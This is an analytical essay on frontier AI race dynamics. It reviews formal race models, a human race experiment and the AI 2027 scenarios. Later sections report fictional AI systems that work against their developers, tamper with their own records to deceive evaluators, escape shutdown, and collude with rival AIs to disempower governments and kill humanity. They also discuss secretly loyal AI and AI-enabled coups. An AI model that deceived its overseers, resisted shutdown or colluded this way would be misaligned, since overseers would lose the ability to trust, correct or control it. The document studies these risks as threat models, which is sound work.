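Google did gain, and in October it was closer to the frontier than at any time since February. Siegler had written in August that it had fallen behind again, and suggested internal politics, a lack of focus and an interest in other kinds of AI as possible reasons. The leaders' restraint could explain Google's gain, but so could Google fixing its own problems.

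The leaders' caution in 2026 did not let the best Chinese developer catch up, but a real slowdown still might. The pause was short and partial, and a loss of 1.7 points would be hard to detect because the scores' margins of error are wider than that. Epoch AI also revises old scores, which makes small changes over time hard to interpret. Gaps between models scored on the same date are more reliable.

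Most of the ability of a model released in September comes from work done before July, so GPT-6 Astra is weak evidence of how much the pause slowed OpenAI. Within days of releasing Astra, OpenAI also announced that a more powerful unreleased model had proved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. Holding models back from the public may not have slowed the company's research at all.

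Meanwhile, AI was doing more of the research, which probably sped up the leaders far more than their caution slowed them. OpenAI might have been further ahead without the pause, but there is no otherwise identical company that didn't pause to compare it with. Anthropic can't be that comparison because it was also holding models back and had different staff, chips and plans.

The same months did not test the second prediction, because none of the proposed federal limits became law. Some rich companies were losing interest in the frontier anyway. Siegler noted that the heads of Microsoft and Amazon had said they were content to let others lead, although both companies still had teams working on advanced models. They own large stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic and can sell access to those companies' models. CSET's *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition* likewise predicted that the industry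 would become less competitive over time because its supply chain and costs favour established companies. If Congress passes a law like Amodei's and fewer companies then compete at the frontier, some of that decline would probably have happened without the law.

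## Race models and what happens to risk as developers are added

No AI catastrophe has happened yet, so nobody can measure how much having more developers at the frontier adds to the risk of one. Economists and other researchers have instead built formal models of AI races, in which each developer chooses how fast or how carefully to work. They then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where no developer gains by changing only its own. In most of these models, more developers mean more risk. But the size of the effect depends heavily on the assumptions, and under some of them developers are safest when they are exactly level with one another.

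### Cutting corners to stay ahead

Much of this work builds on the simple race model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, which stands for its talent and resources, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

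A team's payoff is 1 if it wins and its AI is safe, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival wins safely, the payoff is 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that every team knows every other team's capability, and that the top team is ahead of the runner-up by a gap Δ. The runner-up can win only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, where *s* is now the top team's safety. Its payoff would then be about *s* − Δ. If it lets the top team win, its payoff is (1 − *e*) × *s*. It therefore holds back as long as

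*s* − Δ ≤ (1 − *e*) × *s*, or *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

The top team wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, or 1 if Δ/*e* is more than 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same result. With an enmity (*e*) of 1 and a gap (Δ) of 0.2, the winner's safety is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. If the enmity were 0.5, the chance would be 60 per cent.

More teams make the race more dangerous because they shrink the gap between the top two. If each of *n* teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and 1, their capabilities divide that range into *n* + 1 stretches of equal average length, so the expected gap between the top two is 1/(*n* + 1). With an enmity of 1, the risk is therefore 1 − 1/(*n* + 1), which is 67 per cent with two teams, 75 with three, 80 with four and 83 with five. A sixth team adds only about 2 points. Most of the risk comes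 from having any rival at all, since a lone team has no reason to skimp on safety.

For someone designing a slowdown, the leader's gap over the runner-up (Δ) matters more than the number of teams. If that gap is at least as large as the enmity, the leader can take full precautions however many teams follow it. The fifth company catching up with the third would make no difference, but if the runner-up drew level with the leader, Δ would fall to zero and the winner would take no precautions. On this reasoning, slowing only the leader is the worst kind of slowdown and slowing only the followers is the best. The model fits a real slowdown only loosely, though, because capability in the model is a fixed trait of each team, whereas a real slowdown changes how advanced a team's latest AI is.

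### What teams know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues also work out the risk when teams know less. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster when capabilities range from 0 to 1.

| What each team knows | Enmity 1, two teams | Enmity 1, five teams | Enmity 0.5, two teams | Enmity 0.5, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No capabilities, not even its own | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
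| Only its own capability | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Every team's capability | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

Risk is always lowest when teams know nothing about where they stand in the race. Such a team weighs a slightly better chance of winning against a slightly more dangerous AI if it wins, and it never learns that a rival is close behind. The number of teams still matters, because with five teams each wins only a fifth of the time and so has less to lose by making its own AI more dangerous.

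When every team's capability is public, halving the enmity roughly makes up for adding three teams. The risk is 67 per cent both with two bitter rivals and with five teams that are half as hostile. Sharing the prize could lower enmity. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a rule to the same model that the winner gives part of its profits to good causes. If two bitter rivals each pledge half the prize, and regard the donation as 40 per cent as bad as a disaster, their effective enmity falls from 1 to 0.625 and the risk falls from 67 to 49 per cent. The winner would have to keep its promise after becoming extremely powerful, which Bova and colleagues recognise as a problem.

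More teams can even make the race safer. Suppose capabilities range from 0 to 5 instead of 0 to 1, so that skimping on precautions gains a team relatively little. With an enmity of 0.5 and teams that know only their own capability, the risk is 3.0 per cent with two teams and 1.3 per cent with five. The risk falls because only weak teams take risks here, and the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the best of two. The number of rivals a leader can safely have therefore depends on how much speed a developer gains by neglecting safety, which nobody has measured for frontier AI.

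### Racing at a loss

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed and safety. If more firms share a fixed pool of resources, they spend more of it in total on speed and less on safety, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

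They also find that a firm can expect to gain from reaching AGI only if the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, the expected value of reaching AGI is negative, but the firms race anyway. In an article from the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026), Dziuda explains that they do so because a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it might as well try to win.

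*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) extends this logic. Suppose a catastrophe would reduce every firm's payoff by *D* and has probability *p* no matter who deploys first. If the winner's payoff is *W* − *pD* and the loser's is *L* − *pD*, the advantage of winning is *W* − *L*. The *pD* terms cancel, so a worse catastrophe would not slow any firm down. This holds only if *p* is the same for every possible winner. In Armstrong's race, a runner-up that skimps on safety to win is more likely to cause a catastrophe than the leader it overtakes, so it sometimes holds back.

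Extra resources for each firm always bring AGI sooner, but Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that the effect on danger reverses at the critical number of firms. Below that number, extra resources can make the race safer, since each firm has more to put into precautions as well as speed. Cutting every developer's compute might therefore make the race more dangerous in an industry with only two or three serious competitors. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain.

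However, a new developer can reduce the danger. According to UChicago Harris, a government project that put safety before speed could offer a safer route to AGI and encourage private firms to be more careful. A firm that convincingly committed to working more slowly could also lead its rivals to slow down. A deliberately cautious newcomer would be an exception to Stein-Perlman's expectation that newcomers would be less careful than the leaders of 2023.

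### The price of a month's delay

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantifies a lab's reasons for racing. The model covers the period from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months, and each lab uses half its compute for capabilities research, 5 per cent for safety research and the rest for customers.

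Slowing down gives safety researchers more time to learn before AI reaches each new level, but the world also spends longer with dangerous AI at each level. In Gan's baseline, the benefit of more time to learn outweighs the harm from longer exposure. If safety researchers learned nothing useful, the labs in the model would have no reason to slow down, even together. A lab also has to slow down a lot to gain much time, because its compute doubles every six months. Halving the share of compute it uses for research lengthens the 18 months to only about 22.

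Labs race for a commercial prize and share the danger of a catastrophe, which would destroy the value of every lab. Gan asks how much a month's delay would have to reduce the danger before a lab accepted it. For *N* labs, this hurdle is

hurdle = *N* × *r* + *κ* × (*N* − 1) × *π*.

Here *r* is the monthly discount rate, which measures how much a lab dislikes waiting for its payoff. The second term is the value of a head start, where *κ* measures how much arriving early improves a lab's chance of winning the prize and *π* is the prize's share of the industry's total value.

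With three labs, *r* is 0.25 per cent, *κ* is 0.075 and *π* is a half, so the hurdle is 0.75 per cent plus 7.5 per cent, or about 8.3 per cent a month. The discount rate counts three times because a lab that delays reduces only its own third of the industry's danger. A rule that slowed every lab equally would have a hurdle of only 0.25 per cent, since it would reduce the danger from all three labs and give none of them a head start. The results for different numbers of labs are as follows.

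| Labs | Hurdle per month | Compute used for capability research | Time taken | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 5.0% | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four | 10.6% | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Five | 12.5% | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three under a common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

A fifth lab adds no risk here because four labs already spend everything on capability research except the 5 per cent set aside for safety.

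These percentages depend on assumed inputs and are not forecasts. The 75 per cent and the 18 months come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and Gan set *κ* so that three labs would choose to spend half their compute on research. The model's own contribution is to compare three labs with other numbers of labs, or a race with a common rule. If the risk at full speed were 25 per cent instead of 75, a common rule would reduce it to about 4 per cent, so the race would add 21 points of risk instead of 69.

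Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the risk at 5 to 10 per cent. The calibration fails below about 12 per cent, because labs would then use more than half their compute for research even without a prize. Gan argues that the risk from a full-speed race should be higher than the risk people have in mind when they answer a general question.

The table also assumes that five labs at a given speed are together no more dangerous than two, so all the extra risk comes from the extra speed. This assumption matters more for the effect of adding developers. Gan also tries the alternative, in which each lab adds a fixed hazard of its own. The hurdle is then 7.5 per cent for two labs, 8.3 for three, 8.0 for four and 7.5 for five, so each lab may slow down a little as labs are added beyond the third. Total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated, because there are more labs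 that could cause the catastrophe.

Which assumption is more accurate depends on whether the labs would fail independently, as Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assume in their arithmetic. If they would, each extra lab adds another chance of failure. But if they would all fail in the same way, a fourth lab adds little danger except through its effect on the race.

### Publication, audits and one careful lab

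Gan's most surprising result is that labs would slow to the pace of the common rule, without anyone forcing them, if they all published their findings on capabilities immediately. They would all share one frontier, so a lab could not improve its chance of winning the prize by doing more research. Extra research by one lab would also bring everyone's arrival forward and add to everyone's danger in the same proportion. Each lab would therefore weigh speed against the whole danger, as a common rule does.

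The labs would then be exactly level, which is the most dangerous position in Armstrong's race. Unlike these labs, though, a team in Armstrong's race can still get ahead by cutting corners. The opportunity to gain an advantage drives both races. If that is right, a ceiling that brought many developers level would be fairly safe while it held, and dangerous once it ended or someone could break it.

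In practice, publication falls well short of this ideal. Labs would keep some research private, and foreign rivals would read whatever they published. Publication also takes time, and in Gan's calibration even a four-month head start improves a lab's odds against a rival by about 35 per cent. Ordinary copying keeps followers a few months behind the frontier, so much of the incentive to race remains.

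The White House Accord sets no limit on speed, so in the model it leaves the hurdle at 8.3 per cent and the race continues as before. Its audits might still reduce the danger by making labs do more safety work. If every lab devoted 25 per cent of its compute to safety instead of 5, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 per cent. Labs would respond to the lower danger by increasing capability research from 50 to 75 per cent of their compute, which offsets part of the gain. Under a common rule, devoting the same share of compute to safety would reduce the risk to 4 per cent.

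The model probably exaggerates this response. It leaves out customer revenue, so a lab loses nothing by taking all its compute away from customers, whereas Anthropic or OpenAI would lose most of its revenue. Still, if audits did persuade labs to spend five times as much of their compute on safety, a fall of 21 points would be a large benefit.

A lab that slows down alone reduces risk, though by less than a common rule would. If one of three labs slows to the coordinated pace, the other two cut the share of their compute used for research from 50 to 35 per cent. Risk falls to 57 per cent, a drop about a quarter as large as a common rule would bring. This is more encouraging than Stein-Perlman's view that a lone careful company would hardly delay anything. With a smaller prize, however, rivals would respond to a slight slowdown by speeding up.

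### Restraint that produces ties

The labs in Gan's model choose one research share and keep it. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two firms change speed at any time and respond to each other's past choices. Each firm's speed ranges from 0, a pause, to 1, full speed. A safety threshold, the level of capability that people know how to handle, rises at a steady speed *g*, which is less than 1. There is no danger while the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold. Once that firm is above it, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible, and the risk may grow as the firm moves further above the threshold.

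Racing and restraint can both be equilibria in this model. In the pacing equilibrium, the follower races whenever it is behind. The leader may advance to a chosen distance above the threshold, but then pauses while the threshold rises and the follower catches up. Once the firms are level and on the threshold, they advance together at the threshold's speed and take no further risk.

The leader's restraint therefore puts a second developer at the frontier. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the threshold rises at half of full speed, the leader is at the threshold with a capability of 0.20, and the follower is at 0.10. The leader keeps to the threshold's speed while the follower moves at full speed, so the gap closes by half a unit of capability per unit of time. The follower catches up after 0.2 units of time, when both are at 0.30. Only the leader slows down before the tie, and the tie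 is safe because both firms then hold back.

Whether the firms hold back depends on the hazard, the rate at which disaster occurs above the threshold. A firm's profits grow at a rate *α* with its own capability and fall at a rate *β* with its rival's. Fudenberg and Koh reduce the hazard to a single effective rate and find three regions. The example in the table uses *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = 0.5.

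| Effective hazard | In the example | Possible equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*) × (*α* − *β*) | Below 0.5 | Racing only |
| Between the two limits | 0.5 to 1 | Racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − *g*) × *α* | Above 1 | Pacing, but not a permanent race |

Racing adds 1 − *g* more capability per unit of time than pacing does. If both firms race, each firm's profits grow faster by (1 − *g*) × (*α* − *β*) than if both pace, and if the hazard is below that amount, the firms don't want to slow down even together. A firm that slows down while its rival never does gives up growth of (1 − *g*) × *α*, so slowing down alone is worthwhile only if the hazard exceeds that amount.

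Between the limits, both firms can be better off pacing and still end up racing. With an effective hazard of 0.9, the leader in the example would get 0.3448 by racing from the start, and 0.3396 by slowing down until the follower caught up and the race resumed. That 1.5 per cent difference is enough to keep the leader racing if it expects the follower to race after catching up, but slowing down is worthwhile if it expects the follower to pace.

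Faster progress in safety makes restraint easier to sustain. If the threshold rose at 90 per cent of full speed instead of half, the limits in the example would fall from 0.5 and 1 to 0.1 and 0.2. But if the threshold is far behind the leader, waiting for it to catch up takes too long and exposes the firms to too much danger, so the leader races on. Pacing in this model therefore has to start before AI gets too far ahead of safety.

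The model also assumes that everybody knows where the threshold is. Real developers disagree about how dangerous their next system will be, and two firms that had agreed to stay on the threshold could sincerely disagree about where it is. Each might then mistake the other's honest judgment for cheating.

### Hidden models and mistrust

Firms can respond only to what they see, and Fudenberg and Koh add a lag between building a model and deploying it, during which the rival doesn't know the model exists. If a firm secretly goes at full speed through a lag of *L*, it gains a lead of (1 − *g*) × *L* before its rival can react, where *g* is the speed at which the threshold rises, as a fraction of full speed. With a four-month lag and a threshold rising at half speed, the cheating firm gains a lead equal to two months of full-speed progress.

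If the hazard is below the lower limit, pacing fails however short the lag is. In the middle region, it can work only if the lag is short enough, and if the hazard is very high, it works however long the lag is. Evaluators inside the companies could shorten the lag by reporting on models before release. Amodei has promised to give outsiders the same access as employees, which would provide a check on Anthropic's own safety and also give rivals some reason to believe that Anthropic was not racing in secret.

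In Armstrong's model, by contrast, teams are safest when they know nothing about any team's capabilities. They choose their level of safety once and can't react afterwards, so learning that a rival is close only gives them a reason to cut corners. Firms that keep watching each other can respond to cheating by racing, and that threat deters cheating. Frontier development looks more like this continuing game, since companies release models every few months and watch one another closely. A final race to superintelligence, with no time left to react, would look more like Armstrong's model.

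At a meeting in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor also paused, and Amodei agreed. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) begin *Racing to Ruin* with this exchange and ask why such firms don't stop. In their model, a firm that stops can't start again, and the danger comes only from pushing capabilities further. If each of two firms can immediately see when the other stops, neither pushes the frontier past a certain limit, which is at or beyond the point where a monopolist would stop. The argument also works for more than two firms, so with this visibility, adding competitors doesn't have to lead to an endless race.

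If a firm learns too late that its rival has stopped, both may race until disaster. They do so in every equilibrium if each firm strongly suspects that the other would never stop. With moderate trust, they may either stop at once or race to disaster. Better monitoring can do harm at that level of trust, because each firm would rather wait to see its rival stop first.

Fudenberg and Koh analyse mistrust between only two firms, but it would probably grow with the number of firms. If a leader thinks each rival is 90 per cent likely to stop when others do, and judges each independently, it is 90 per cent confident that a single rival will stop but only 59 per cent confident that all of them will if there are five. A slowdown that brought five companies level would then require much better evidence of good faith than one that brought two level.

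### People in a two-player race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play such a race for points. They recruited participants online, paired them and told them to act as rival companies. The main analysis covers 338 people and 2,888 decisions.

In each round, each player chose safe or unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward 1 step, and an unsafe one moved the player 1.5 steps. The unsafe choice also earned more points immediately, with 2.4 instead of 1 if the other player chose safe development and 2 instead of 0.6 if the other chose unsafe. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each further round. The player in front at the end won 100 points, and tied players split them.

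A player who won or tied could still suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of the player's choices that had been unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group. In a race of the expected length, nine rounds, two players who were always safe would get about 59 points each. Two who were always unsafe would average about 61 points each with a maximum risk of 10 per cent, 27 with 60 per cent and 7 with 90 per cent.

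Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum was 90 per cent than when it was 60. They found no difference, although two reckless players stood to lose far more in the riskier version. People's general willingness to take risks, measured in a separate task, did not predict their choices either. The group with a maximum of 10 per cent, which they added later, did behave differently. Their regression and discussion suggest that this group took more risks than the others, though the caption to one figure states the opposite.

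The clearest pattern was players imitating their rivals. A player whose rival had just made an unsafe choice had about 2.4 times the odds of making one too, or about 1.8 times in the most detailed version of the analysis. This fits Fudenberg and Koh's account, in which firms hold back until they see a rival race.

The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. After a round in which both players had been safe, each step a player was ahead lowered their odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter. That result was barely statistically significant, and only when the analysis controlled for how each player had started. For players who had just taken a risk while their rival played safe, the estimate was in the opposite direction. In the simpler analysis, being ahead was associated with slightly more unsafe play, if anything. Unsafe choices also move a player ahead, so it is difficult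 to separate the effect of position from the effect of habit.

All these patterns came from exploratory analysis, after the planned tests found nothing. Every race had two players, so the experiment can't show how adding more would change the risk. If one reckless player is enough to make the others reckless, a larger group is more likely to include one, but this is a guess. The risk fell only on the player who took it. An AI catastrophe would harm everyone, so a company bears a smaller share of the harm from its own recklessness than these players did.

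### What the models leave out

The risk in these models is almost entirely the risk of an accident. A race ends well if the winner's AI does what its developer wants, so a single developer looks safest almost by definition. The models leave out the danger that a sole winner would abuse its power. Teams in Armstrong's model may cut corners because they fear a rival's victory, but the victory itself doesn't count towards the risk.

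The race models also leave out war. A losing team can work faster or take fewer precautions, but it can't sabotage the leader, steal its AI model or seek military help. Armstrong and colleagues also exclude teams hostile enough to prefer a disaster to a rival's success. This is a reasonable simplification for a race between companies, but much less reasonable for one between the United States and China.

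Rivals might also protect people in ways the models don't include. A competitor with equally good AI could expose a company's hidden failures, defend others against an AI that had escaped control, or help restrain a company that grew too powerful. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model do restrain each other, but only because each can threaten to speed up.

Customers can also push developers to make AI safer. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) describes a provider that sells AI access to other firms, which bear costs when the AI is unsafe and will pay more for a safer one. More competition among those firms generally leads the provider to invest more in safety. But this competition is among buyers rather than developers, and buyers can reward a developer only for preventing harms that would cost them money.

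This matters when someone uses a race model to argue for fewer developers. By Gan's figures, going from three labs to two reduces the chance of catastrophe by 22 percentage points. If it also raised the chance of war or some other equally terrible outcome by more than that, the world would be worse off with two labs.

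## The AI 2027 scenario, in which one developer pulls ahead

A lone developer looks safest in race models because those models leave out what it might do with its power. *AI 2027* by Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues (2025) includes that danger. It is a fictional month-by-month forecast in which one American company, OpenBrain, automates AI research and pulls ahead of everyone else. The story splits into two endings in October 2027, when OpenBrain must decide whether to keep using an AI that its safety team distrusts. In one ending, an AI kills humanity. In the other, a committee of 10 to 20 people controls the most powerful AI in the world.

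The scenario draws on trend lines, about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. In the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026), Lifland says that such a detailed story is less likely to come true than a vague one, but that specific hypotheses are still worth having. In the group's forecasts, 2027 was the most likely single year, but the median dates were later.

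In AI 2027, the leading Chinese developer, DeepCent, is about six months behind OpenBrain in mid-2026, which is close to most estimates of the real gap. The scenario also puts OpenBrain's other rivals three to nine months behind it, but the real OpenAI and Anthropic were level in November 2026.

### How acceleration enlarges a lead

OpenBrain pulls ahead because its AIs do more and more of its research. *AI 2027* expresses the effect as a multiplier on algorithmic progress. With a multiplier of 10, the company improves its algorithms as much in one month as it would have in ten months without AI, so a three-month lead is worth 30 months of ordinary algorithmic progress. Capability as a whole grows less quickly, because about half of normal progress comes from adding compute, which the AIs don't speed up. This gives

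overall speed = (multiplier + 1) / 2.

The multipliers below come from the scenario. The last column shows how much progress a three-month lead would represent if each multiplier held for the full three months.

| Date in the scenario | Multiplier | Overall speed | Three-month lead, in months of ordinary progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI helps | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| January 2027 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| June 2027 | 10 | 5.5 | 16.5 |
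| August 2027 | 25 | 13 | 39 |
| September 2027 | 50 | 25.5 | 76.5 |

At the Epoch index's trend of 14 points a year, a follower three months behind would normally trail by 3.5 points and have a slightly worse product. At the scenario's June 2027 speed, those three months would equal 16.5 months of ordinary progress. The follower would trail by about 19 points, a whole generation of models, which is the distance from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra. If evaluators are right that Anthropic's pace had doubled by the autumn of 2026, the real frontier was already moving at about the scenario's January 2027 speed.

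The gap grows because the leader speeds up first. If every developer became 5.5 times as fast on the same day, the gap in progress would stay the same, and a follower three months behind would reach the leader's position on that day in just over two weeks. In an intelligence explosion, however, each developer speeds up only once its own AI is good enough. In August 2027, OpenBrain has a multiplier of 25 and DeepCent, two months behind, has a multiplier of 10. By the formula, OpenBrain makes 13 months of ordinary progress each month and DeepCent makes 5.5, so the gap widens by 7.5 months of progress every month.

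Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein quote an older version of this argument by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In his example, one project is six months ahead of the next. Each project takes nine months to get from human-level AI to a crossover point, where the AI starts to do most of the work of improving itself, and three more months to reach strong superintelligence. The leader therefore finishes three months before the follower reaches the crossover point. Bostrom says this would give the leader a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to override all rivals.

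If the same process took ten years and the lead were still six months, the crossover point would come after 90 months and superintelligence after 120. When the leader finished, the follower would be at month 114, four fifths of the way from the crossover point to superintelligence.

Preventing the acceleration therefore keeps followers close in capability, even if they remain as many months behind. Delaying the acceleration doesn't do this unless followers use the time to catch up, because the leader still pulls away once its AI takes over the research. Someone who mainly fears a runaway leader should care most about limiting how much AI speeds up AI research.

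### What the two endings do to the number of developers

By October 2027, OpenBrain's newest model, Agent-4, seems to be working against the company, and DeepCent is two months behind. A committee of company and government representatives votes on whether to keep using Agent-4.

In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's goals. China's leader offers large concessions in return for a pause, but the US refuses because it is winning. DeepCent still has a mildly superhuman AI by early 2028, so for a year or more there are two superhuman systems. They agree to support each other against humans, and in 2029 they persuade both governments to replace them with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1, which has no rival and kills everyone in 2030.

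In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down, and OpenBrain soon shuts down Agent-4. The replacement speeds up research by a factor of 20 instead of 70, and DeepCent starts to catch up. In November, to protect the lead, the US government uses emergency powers to effectively close the AI projects of five trailing American companies and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain. This raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI compute from 20 to 50 per cent, five times DeepCent's share. DeepCent still joins OpenBrain at the frontier by December, as critics of leader-only slowdowns would predict, but the extra compute puts OpenBrain ahead again by February 2028.

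In July, once those five companies could no longer compete, they pushed for regulation to slow OpenBrain, but OpenBrain had too much support from the President.

*Thoughts on AI 2027*, a reply from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls the race ending the only realistic path and the slowdown ending wildly optimistic. Kokotajlo and colleagues concede that the slowdown ending makes optimistic assumptions about alignment. Those assumptions matter because a small group can abuse a superintelligence only if it obeys them. People who think nobody will be able to control such an AI have less reason to worry about which company builds it.

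### Several developers as a check on power

Most of the scenario's writers have since changed their minds about the size of the lead. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* predicts that the winner of a race would probably not be far ahead. It still predicts that, if the winner managed to align its AI, a tiny group would control the world's only superintelligences for some months and could use them to take over the world.

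Cotra (2026) explains in *Could a company overpower nations?* why a company in that position would be hard to resist. People increasingly need AI to protect themselves from AI, for instance to find software flaws before attackers do. If one company's AI is far better than any other, people can defend themselves against it only with that company's own product. The police and the armed forces would depend on a single supplier, whose AI might secretly be loyal to the company's chief executive. The company could also keep its best AI to itself and rapidly develop weapons that threatened the US military.

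Coups have always needed people, some of whom may refuse to take part. An army of obedient robots would remove that obstacle. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) warn in *AI-enabled coups* that a few officials could gain exclusive access to AI with superhuman skills in weapons development, strategy, persuasion and hacking. They recommend that AI projects share their best systems with several stakeholders, and that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers. Putting the state in charge of AI wouldn't solve the problem, since they count heads of state, military officials and leaders of AI projects among the most likely plotters.

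Buying from several providers makes it more likely that some of a military's AI is disloyal, but much less likely that all of it is. Suppose each provider has a 5 per cent chance of selling AI with a secret loyalty, independently of the others. A military that relies on one provider has a 5 per cent chance that all its AI is disloyal. If it divides its systems equally among three, the chance that at least a third are disloyal rises to 14 per cent, but the chance that all are disloyal falls to about 1 in 8,000.

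A single developer can also answer to several people. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, every member of the committee can read all the others' conversations with the AI, so nobody can secretly use it to plot against the rest. That protection fails if the members agree to keep power for themselves, since outsiders probably could not stop them. The scenario leaves open whether the committee does this.

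Cotra does not favour trying to keep several companies level, because it would be hard to arrange and a tighter race leaves less time for safety work. Instead, Cotra suggests two rules, with a third party checking compliance. Companies would have to sell any model they use internally and train their models to obey the law rather than the company. The sales rule would give outsiders access to the best AI even if there were only one leading developer. It would also give rivals more to copy, so it might keep several companies close to the frontier anyway.

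### The odds that one AI is trustworthy

Having several developers also makes it more likely that people can trust at least one AI, which could then help them restrain the others. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) changes *AI 2027* so that two American rivals are only one month behind OpenBrain. One of them builds a largely trustworthy AI, Elara-3. The government has Elara-3 and Agent-4 test each other, and Elara-3 correctly concludes that Agent-4 is hostile. But Agent-4 has tampered with its own records and casts suspicion on Elara-3, so the human scientists find the results ambiguous. The President shuts Agent-4 down anyway, but it has already escaped. With Elara-3's help, humanity still survives and keeps a quarter of the resources in space.

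This outcome is much better for people than extinction, but it depends on a President making the right choice when the evidence is unclear. The scenario's author is also more optimistic about alignment than the rest of the group.

To calculate how the odds change with more developers, suppose that each independently has an 80 per cent chance of building a trustworthy AI.

| Developers | At least one trustworthy AI | At least one untrustworthy AI |
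|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 20% |
| 2 | 96% | 36% |
| 3 | 99% | 49% |
| 5 | over 99.9% | 67% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 89% |

With three developers, at least one trustworthy AI is almost certain, and adding more developers mostly increases the chance of an untrustworthy one. If each developer had only a 10 per cent chance of building a trustworthy AI, adding developers would help more. The chance of at least one trustworthy AI would rise from 10 per cent with one developer to 27 per cent with three and 65 per cent with ten, although trustworthy AIs would usually be heavily outnumbered.

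Cotra expects developers to use similar training methods, which would limit this benefit. If there is a 15 per cent chance that a shared method makes every developer's AI untrustworthy, the chance that at least one is trustworthy cannot exceed 85 per cent, however many developers there are.

A trustworthy AI is only useful if it can stop a hostile one. AI Futures Project notes that a trustworthy AI can truthfully argue that it is honest, and can expect human help if people can tell which AI is which. A hostile AI can attack wherever attack is easier than defence, without anyone's permission. If attack is often easier, the rising chance of an untrustworthy AI matters more than the rising chance of a trustworthy one.

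### Cooperation between rival AIs

The argument for a safeguard also assumes that the AIs remain rivals. Cotra grants that if the AIs running the American and Chinese militaries were both badly misaligned, they might cooperate to disempower both governments, even if they wanted different things. The race ending of *AI 2027* describes how they might do this without trusting each other. The two AIs design a new AI, Consensus-1, to serve both their interests, and the two countries gradually replace their old chips with new ones that run it. If one side cheats when the replacement is 30 per cent complete, it has to fight that 30 per cent of its own infrastructure as well as everything the other side has.

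Not every such deal is against all humans. In the slowdown ending, DeepCent's AI secretly betrays China to an American AI that is aligned with its makers, in return for a share of space resources. In the version with closer American rivals, Agent-4 and the Chinese AI join forces before negotiating with Elara-3. All three stories end with Consensus-1, but they are closer to one piece of evidence than three, because the third story's author took the idea from *AI 2027* after trying two other endings.

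Collusion is probably most likely between two AIs of similar strength. A much stronger AI would gain little by colluding with a weaker one, and a larger group would find it harder to keep a plot secret. If each AI independently has a 20 per cent chance of being untrustworthy, the chance that all are untrustworthy is 4 per cent with two AIs and 0.8 per cent with three. A slowdown that leaves exactly two developers level might therefore favour collusion, while a third independent AI would make it considerably harder.

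### Losing control without a plot

Competition could also take control away from people without any AI planning it. The AI researcher Andrew Critch has described automated companies that trade more and more with one another and drift away from human needs, with no single company or AI to blame. Jan Kulveit and colleagues call a broader version of this process gradual disempowerment. They argue that economies and governments serve people partly because they need people's work and support, and that AI would weaken this need.

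If ten companies all require a person to approve every major decision, and approval takes a day, one of them can react faster and win customers by letting its AI decide alone. The others then have to do the same or shrink, even though all ten might have preferred to keep human approval. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* argues for taking decentralised AI more seriously, but lists such multipolar traps among its risks. It suggests that personal AI assistants could help people make and keep agreements. In a military example from *AI 2027*, American commanders overcome their discomfort about taking humans out of the loop because they believe China is building terrifying new weapons.

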